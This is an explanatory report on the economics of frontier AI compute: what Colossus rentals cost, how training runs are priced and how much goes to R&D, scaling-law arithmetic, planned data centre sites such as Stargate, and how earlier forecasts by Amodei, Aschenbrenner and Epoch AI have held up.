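Google and Anthropic both pay well above the roughly $2.50 per GPU-hour it costs to supply chips at a new site. Still, it is odd that Google pays more than twice as much as Anthropic.

Much of the difference probably comes from the chips. Anthropic's deal covers all of Colossus 1, which has about 230,000 GPUs, many of them older and slower. If Anthropic's other 95,000 GPUs are in Colossus 2, it has the equivalent of about 520,000 H100s and pays about $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour. If all of Google's GPUs match those in Colossus 2, it has about 278,000 H100-equivalents and pays about $4.50 for each per hour. Google's price is then less than 40% higher, and Anthropic's much larger order could explain some of that. However, Epoch AI does not list Google among the users of Colossus 2, so Google's chips may be somewhere else and this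 estimate of its price may be off.

In the second quarter of 2026, cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in revenue at SpaceX's AI segment, SiliconANGLE reported. The segment still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The $1.6 billion is less than two months of Anthropic's full rent, so the tenants were evidently not yet paying in full. Even at full rates, the three contracts would cover only about two-fifths of SpaceX's AI capital spending in the third quarter.

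### Testing the one-month payback

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* includes a remarkable claim, that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. It relies on a figure from SpaceX's March draft, in which the company said it had built the first two clusters of Colossus 2 for $2.7 million per megawatt. Those clusters have 430 megawatts of compute power between them, so the sum is presumably:

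430 MW × $2.7 million ≈ $1.16 billion

At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's rent would cover that in 28 days. (Morningstar also says that payback would take 2.2 months if the cost were double, which does not fit, because twice less than one month is less than two.)

The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. SpaceX describes it as "data center construction costs" and compares it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt for everything except servers and networks. The $2.7 million is also too low to include chips. At that rate, the first cluster would have cost $567 million, or about $5,200 for each of its 110,000 GPUs. Van Nieuwerburgh's price of about $4 million for a rack of 72 GPUs is more than ten times as much per GPU.

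SpaceX removed the $2.7 million figure from the public version of its filing, where it says only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". It is unclear whether the figure includes the turbines and batteries, or the purchase of the existing building. The figure could be accurate for a narrow set of costs.

Morningstar also wrongly compares the rent on one set of chips with the cost of building a smaller and partly different set. The two clusters contain 220,000 GPUs, while Anthropic's rent covers about 325,000, many of them at Colossus 1.

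Including the chips changes the answer completely:

| Cost counted | $ billion | Months of Anthropic's rent |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the first two Colossus 2 clusters, at SpaceX's figure | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus servers and networks at Epoch AI's rate | 13.9 | 11 |
| The same clusters at Epoch AI's full estimate | 18.6 | 15 |
| All of Colossus 1 and 95,000 GPUs in Colossus 2 | 20.6 | 16.5 |

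The last row is the fairest comparison because it sets the rent against the cost of the chips Anthropic appears to be renting. Running costs such as electricity and maintenance would take about $40 million a month from the rent and lengthen the payback period to about 17 months. Interest and tax would lengthen it further.

SpaceX's actual spending offers a rough check on these estimates. From the start of 2023 to the end of June 2026, its AI segment spent about $42 billion on capital assets, including whatever X bought and any advance payments for the next phase. Epoch AI's estimate for both Memphis sites in June was $48.7 billion. xAI may therefore have built somewhat more cheaply than Epoch AI's flat rate implies. If it kept construction at $2.7 million per megawatt across Colossus 2, that alone would lower the estimate by about $9 billion. The actual payback period could then be a few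 months shorter, but still much longer than one month.

Recovering the cost in seventeen months would still be excellent for equipment that may last five years. If Anthropic stays until May 2029, it will pay about $45 billion, more than twice the estimated cost of the hardware and buildings it uses.

But Anthropic can leave sooner, because either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceWar. Three months' rent is $3.75 billion, less than a fifth of that cost. SpaceX counts $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud contracts it signed in the second quarter, SiliconANGLE reported. That is less than a third of the face value of Anthropic's contract alone, most likely because SpaceX counts only the part its customers cannot cancel. If Anthropic left early, SpaceX would still have the chips but would need to find another tenant at the market rate at the time.

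## What it costs to develop a model on such a cluster

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips, servers and network used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. It puts the amortised cost of the training run, including electricity, at only about $40 million.

### Pricing one training run

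Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value because better ones come out, and they treat physical wear as too small to matter. Historically, the performance that a dollar buys has improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. A chip is therefore worth about 72% of its price after one year. Two formulas follow from this:

start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

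amortised cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last part of the formula, 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.32, is the rate at which a new chip loses value, as a fraction of its price per year. Treating that rate as constant overstates the loss, but only slightly for a run of a few months.

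In this example, training runs for 90 days on a cluster like the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 chips. The chips are new when training starts, and their assumed price is $35,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network.

Purchase: 100,000 × $35,000 = $3.5 billion

Chip-hours: 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million

Amortised cost: $35,000 × (216 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $280 million

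The purchase price is more than twelve times the amortised cost. If the chips were already a year old, the same run would cost about $200 million. Spreading the price evenly over five years would give about $170 million. In Cottier and colleagues' historical estimates, varying the depreciation rate between 0.10 and 0.18 changed costs by at most 15% on average. The effect is limited because faster depreciation makes a run use up more of a chip's value but also means the chip was worth less when the run began.

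They estimate electricity separately:

energy cost = price per kWh × rated power per chip × average share of rated power × PUE × chip-hours

For GPUs they assume that average power is 75% of the rated maximum, and for owners other than hyperscalers they use a PUE of 1.25. With Colossus 1's 1.23 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents, the example becomes:

$0.0834 × 1.23 × 0.75 × 1.25 × 216 million ≈ $21 million

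That brings the run to about $300 million, of which electricity is 7%.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced each run as if the developer had rented the chips, multiplying chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly rate. At $2 an hour, the example would cost $432 million. Across their models, this method gave about twice the amortised cost on average. They consider it an overestimate, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private discounts. But some of the gap is a real cost, because the rental price has to cover the building, which the amortised figure leaves out along with interest on borrowed money.

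Only two models had public records good enough to test the estimates against. According to the team's logbook, training Meta's OPT-175B took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the project's budget implies about $1.2 million, which is between the two methods' estimates. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, but two small models are weak evidence. The true amortised cost of a model trained on GPUs could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times the study's estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. The estimate of the hardware's purchase price is less uncertain, at $400 million to $1.6 billion.

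### Forty-one models and a forecast

Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. The amortised cost of such models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud prices and on purchase costs both gave a factor of 2.5 a year, so the growth rate seems more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model.

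The estimated growth in costs depends on what Google pays for its own chips, TPUs. Google does not sell them, so the study estimated a price of about $5,000 each from manufacturing costs and comparable GPUs. Without the models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth rises to about threefold a year.

The study also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64% and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff figures include equity, which is hard to value at a start-up. Without equity, staff accounted for 19% to 33%. The staff figures also depend on guesses about how much time each person named in a model's technical report spent on the model. GPT-4's report lists 284 contributors and Gemini's lists 941.

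Those shares describe models from 2020 to 2023, and the authors warned against extrapolating them. For a rough comparison, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $2.7 billion on inference. That leaves $2.9 billion, or 41% of the spending outside inference, for salaries and everything else. The share for research staff must be lower, since the $2.9 billion also covers offices, lawyers and a sales force.

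The study's best-known result is its forecast that the most expensive training run would cost about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. The forecast starts from the $40 million cost of GPT-4, the most expensive model in the data, and assumes that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected costs to rise faster. He said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

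### Whether the forecast held

Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, from the length of the training run and the size of the cluster, which it judged partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

| GPT-4.5 training run | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Rent per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million for GPT-4.5, and Aigazine quotes $400 million from Epoch AI's chart. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at cloud prices, twice its amortised cost, the trend implies a cost of roughly $500 million two years later. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is slightly lower, but well within the error. Amodei's figure of $1 billion for a training run looks premature, at least for OpenAI, although GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion if all three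 inputs were at the high end of their ranges.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this trend. According to Epoch AI, it used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the last. Epoch AI read this as a pause, because the compute available to OpenAI was growing faster than its training runs, so later runs could use much more.

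No reliable cost for a single 2026 training run seems to be public, so the evidence is indirect. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6% of the company's 2024 compute budget. The same share of $50 billion would be $2.9 billion at cloud prices, or very roughly $1.5 billion amortised. If the share had halved, the amortised cost would be about $0.7 billion, just short of the forecast.

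So the forecast was on course in early 2025 and is probably about right now. This finding is weaker than a published bill would be because it assumes that OpenAI still puts a similar share of its compute into its largest run. One reason to doubt this is that a growing amount of compute goes into work outside such runs.

### Everything outside the final run

Before committing a whole cluster to a training recipe for months, a developer trains smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* says the purpose of such experiments is to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. Some experiments fail, and some finished models turn out too weak to release. The $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek quoted for one of its models excludes this earlier work.

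Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The final training runs for the models released around that time, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, came to only about $480 million. Reports based on documents shown to investors put the year's compute at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research cost had been spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and added the $3 billion for training.

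The documents date from September 2024, so they included projections for the last quarter. The two-year assumption is a guess, but it hardly affects the result. Final runs would have made up 12% of R&D compute if OpenAI had incurred $1 billion in research compute instead of $2 billion, and 8% if it had incurred $3 billion.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, which helps test whether OpenAI was unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models the two companies had released. The dollar amounts for final runs below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

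| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can see what worked for the leaders. MiniMax seems to fit that pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs also depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Without Hailuo, the estimate drops to 12.2%. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies, which seems right. There is better evidence that final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three.

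These are shares of spending. The final training run's share of computation would usually be larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs crash or researchers stop to find a bug.

The company totals also fit poorly with the multiplier in the older study. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. From this they estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development cost $90 million. They had some evidence for the range, since the OPT-175B team put its total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's compute. But the table implies a multiplier of about ten for OpenAI, eight for Z.ai and four for MiniMax.

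The multipliers differ partly because the lower one covers only work towards one model, while a company's R&D budget also covers basic research and models it never releases. Practice may also have changed since GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, which date from 2020 to 2022. For GPT-4.5, the estimated development cost is about $900 million or $4 billion depending on the multiplier, so anyone quoting a development cost should say which kind they used.

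Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the change in practice. In this stage, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to Epoch AI, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Since then, reinforcement learning, grading models and the generation of artificial training data have all come to use significant amounts.

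Reinforcement learning is also an expensive way to buy arithmetic. To turn a number of operations into dollars, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. They assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts one piece at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. They put it at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, an inconsistency that shows how little outsiders know about it. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $22 million at 25% utilisation and $112 million at 5%, so two models with the same total training compute could differ a lot in cost. Denain and Wu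 count reinforcement learning as part of the final run when it goes into a released model, and count trial runs of it as experiments.

Data and evaluation are harder to price. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of acquiring data. The breakdown of OpenAI's compute includes the chips that generate artificial data, but not payments to publishers or to people who write and grade examples. Evaluation (testing a model's abilities and safety) is part of R&D compute, and few companies say how much it takes.

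In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic's own snapshot covered 13 to 20 July, when safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute and research driven by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The second figure points to a cost that barely existed when Cottier and colleagues wrote, which is the compute for AI systems that do part of the research staff's work. A single week may be unrepresentative, though, since one large training run starting or finishing could shift every share.

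Anthropic's stock market filing covers a longer period in less detail. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to R&D and an estimated third or less to serving customers. R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, more than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, total compute spending was nearly $10 billion, more than in the first half, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

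### Paying for a model and getting into the business

An investor judging whether a model earns back its cost needs amortised figures, because the chips outlast the model. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The chips may work for five years. Charging the whole cluster to one model would make almost any model look very unprofitable, but counting only the final training run would understate the cost, since the model's revenue also has to help cover experiments, failures and salaries.

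Company accounts avoid some of these problems because they total all spending. Anthropic had $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That left about $7.3 billion after compute to cover staff and other costs. This figure doesn't measure the return on any particular model, because the revenue came partly from earlier models and some of the R&D was for future ones. But it suggests that a leading developer can pay for very expensive research out of sales.

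A newcomer has no such sales and needs the money before it has a model to sell. If it buys its own cluster, the barrier is the acquisition cost, which in the 100,000-chip example is $3.5 billion for hardware plus roughly $1.5 billion for the site, at Epoch AI's rate of $12 million per megawatt. The amortised cost of the run is only $300 million. Even $5 billion would not be enough to compete at the frontier today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A copy of that fleet would cost about $55 billion at Colossus 2's estimated cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, buildings included, though OpenAI needs much of its fleet to serve customers.

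Renting spreads the purchase price over time, but providers at this scale want long commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by its November filing and run as far as 2045. This total overstates the price of entry because it covers almost two decades of expected growth, including the chips that will serve customers. Not all of it is binding, either. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in an earlier version of the filing was conditional or came with a right to terminate. The $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026 is closer to the price of entry, but it also includes the cost of serving customers.

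The rent for R&D compute alone is a better measure for a company that only wants to build a model. If Anthropic still spent about half of its compute budget on R&D in the third quarter of 2026, that half came to nearly $5 billion. A newcomer would need about $20 billion a year to match that spending.

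## Why each step up costs more, and how large the planned clusters are

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of that pays for serving a growing number of customers. The rest goes toward improving models, and each gain in quality requires several times as much compute as the one before.

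### The scaling law and its arithmetic

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, most with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

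L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. E remains however large both become, because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is:

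C ≈ 6 × N × D

The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded one exponent too coarsely, and their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected formula is:

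L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who always picks the best balance will see the reducible error, L − E, fall in proportion to C^−0.178. (The exponent is ab ÷ (a + b).) It follows that:

Reducible error left after using 10 times the compute: 10^−0.178 ≈ 0.66

Compute needed to halve the reducible error: 2^(1 ÷ 0.178) ≈ 49 times

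Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about fifty times the compute. With the original constants, halving it would take nearly ninety times.

The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and to runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 times its compute.

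| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The last row is close to the largest training run on public record, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The row is also far outside the range of the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that this type of formula predicts loss less accurately the further it extrapolates. E alone has a standard error of 0.03, equal to most of the reducible error in the last row. The general pattern of shrinking gains is much better supported than the exact values.

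Better chips offset part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold step in compute takes about 17 months and raises training costs about sixfold. Cottier and colleagues estimated slower cost growth, 2.4-fold a year, for models up to 2023.

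### Whether more compute still buys more ability

A fall in loss from 1.92 to 1.89 is weak evidence of what a model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of them easy to predict, so a small change in it can accompany a large change in how often the long programs it writes work.

METR measures ability more directly with its "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate. Ten times the compute went with tasks roughly ten times as long, so by this measure returns have not diminished.

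Two quantities that both grow exponentially will always look proportional, so the match could be a coincidence. Whitfill and colleagues offer a mechanism in which compute helps twice, once by making training runs larger and once by paying for the experiments that produce better algorithms:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra training compute, and λ ÷ β is the rate at which experimental compute turns into better algorithms. If the mechanism is right, models built with the same methods at different sizes should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The models in two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, roughly do. A single slope explains 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.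 But the lines flatten somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. They don't consider the test decisive.

A larger data set supports the same conclusion. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed how 809 models released up to March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, with developer and release period held constant. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

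Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which is probably too high. They take Meta's Llama 2 as the best model of the period up to September 2023, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. Starting from a weaker and smaller model exaggerates the growth in frontier compute, which they put at nearly 5,000-fold in about two years. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year would give about 25-fold over the same period.

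Nobody outside the companies can repeat these analyses for the newest models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found no training compute estimates for the closed 2026 models it covered. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

There is good evidence that progress sped up, though. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models have gained only 6 points a year. The extra progress came with two newer uses of compute, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time, which the formula for pre-training loss does not cover.

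How far reinforcement learning will scale is unclear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the share of problems solved as an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to results from training a 14-billion-parameter model: an S-curve and one in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted well, but they predict different results beyond the measured range, where a developer considering a much larger run needs a prediction.

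Longer reasoning helps without retraining. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at two settings for run-time compute. The higher setting shifted the model 7.8 percentage points towards reasoning on the paper's measure of the balance between reasoning and coding.

### Competition and customers

Competition may justify continued spending even when diminishing returns would give a developer with no competitors a reason to stop. A customer with a hard problem may want the best model available, even if the second-best is only slightly worse. A small lead could then bring in most of the revenue, which could justify paying six times as much for a modest improvement. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, which is consistent with this argument. But the same would happen if loyal customers upgraded to their supplier's latest model, so it is weak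 evidence that small leads between companies matter.

No developer has an overwhelming lead in hardware. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The ranges of the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap widely. A rival could catch up with any of these developers in a year or so of fast building, which gives them all a reason to keep building.

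A large cluster is less risky than a single training run because a company can also use the chips to serve customers, earning revenue even if the new model disappoints. OpenAI's power capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and in 2025 roughly half of its compute went to inference. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

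Buying too much is risky because a developer has to commit to chips and buildings long before it knows its future revenue. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was spending more cautiously than the hyperscalers because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's spending since then suggests that strong demand, or fear of running short of capacity, outweighed much of that caution.

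### The sites under construction

Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, is the best-documented plan. It has seven US sites, listed here with total facility power from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026).

| Stargate site | Planned power (GW) | Projected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
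| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Late 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Late 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Late 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Unknown | Grid |

Together, the sites would draw more than 9 gigawatts, about as much as New York City at its peak. Their computing power would equal about 20 million H100s, which was all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. If the $500 billion covers only these sites, they would cost more than $50 billion per gigawatt, above the usual $30 billion to $45 billion for a new site. The on-site power plants may explain part of the difference.

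Other companies are building on a similar scale. In November Epoch AI ranked Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as the largest planned data centre, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, should reach 1,925 megawatts that year, and Meta's Hyperion 1,632. At Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the three sites would cost about $86 billion, $73 billion and $62 billion.

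Anthropic relies on many partners besides Amazon. *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's power use by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, reports that the company had contracts for 15 gigawatts of compute by October 2026. Only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that was tied to particular sites. The rest is a commitment to buy capacity that may not have a location yet, so it is less certain than a building that already appears in satellite images.

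Later sites should get much more computing out of each watt and dollar. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the Doña Ana site for $66.3 billion, or about $13,000 each, compared with about $32,000 at Colossus 2. The projection assumes that chips keep getting more efficient at the usual rate and that a watt of capacity costs no more than it does now.

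Even so, the known plans fall well short of the recent trend. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would reach about 18 million by the end of 2028, more than three times the figure for New Mexico. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most sites that could set the record by then should already be under construction. A very fast builder could still exceed the known plans, and SpaceX says it is aiming for 13 gigawatts across several sites in 2027. If no builder does, growth at single sites will slow in 2028.

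### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2024 Amodei predicted on a podcast that training runs would reach $10 billion or even $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. Later that year he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that developers were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion and might go above $10 billion in 2026, Data Center Dynamics reported. He expected them to aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

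The 2026 prediction was too low for clusters, since Colossus 2 has already cost about $47 billion. It was probably too high for single training runs, because indirect evidence suggests a cost of roughly $1 billion to $3 billion for the largest run of 2026. A $100 billion site in 2027 looks unlikely, because the most expensive site that Epoch AI lists as due for completion that year is Colossus 2, at $58 billion.

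Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed forecast in June 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he projected the growth of training compute to 2030.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest training cluster | What happened, or what is under construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, billions of dollars, 0.1 GW | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.13 GW |
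| 2026 | 1 million, tens of billions, 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, about $47 billion, 1.2 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million, hundreds of billions, 10 GW | Largest sites: 5.1 million, up to $86 billion, up to 2.3 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million, over $1 trillion, 100 GW | Nothing comparable |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts for 2024 and 2026 were right. For 2028, the largest sites under construction have about half the compute he forecast and less than a quarter of the power. A developer could close some of the gap by training one model across several sites. In a note in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner says a cluster of about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, which readers miss when they cite him for the idea that AGI needs a trillion dollars.

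Other projections for 2030 are far lower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a leading system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. It suggests that the chips and the money are likely to be available, but that a single site is unlikely to get so much power.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run that each technical constraint would allow by 2030, without considering whether anyone would pay for it. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

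| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint exists because some training steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips are available. After weighing all five constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

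The New Mexico site gives a way to check that. Its chips should peak at about 10²² operations per second. At 30% utilisation, a 300-day run would come to:

1.01 × 10²² × 0.30 × 300 × 86,400 s ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Two or three such sites together could therefore do the training run Epoch AI considered. The hardware could be available by 2030 if the sites open on time and their owners set aside that much capacity for most of a year.

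### Limits that money removes slowly

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint to bind, and some builders already plan to generate their own. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have their own gas plants. Better Data Center Project found that data centre developers across the US plan 177 gigawatts of on-site gas power. That is about 15% of the country's generating capacity, and manufacturers seem unlikely to be able to supply it quickly. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that waiting times for the largest gas turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers had sold their output through 2027.

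Generating equipment is cheap compared with the chips it powers. Anthropic recently bought 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $2 billion per gigawatt, which is about a twentieth of what a typical data centre costs per gigawatt. It could have paid double without changing the economics of a site much. But higher bids mostly move a buyer up the queue, and they add little to total supply until manufacturers expand.

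Some builders use other technology. The New Mexico site will have up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which produce electricity through a chemical reaction and need no turbine. About 80% of the on-site capacity for Anthropic's data centres consists of engines and simple turbines. These burn more gas per unit of electricity than a modern combined-cycle plant but are quicker to install.

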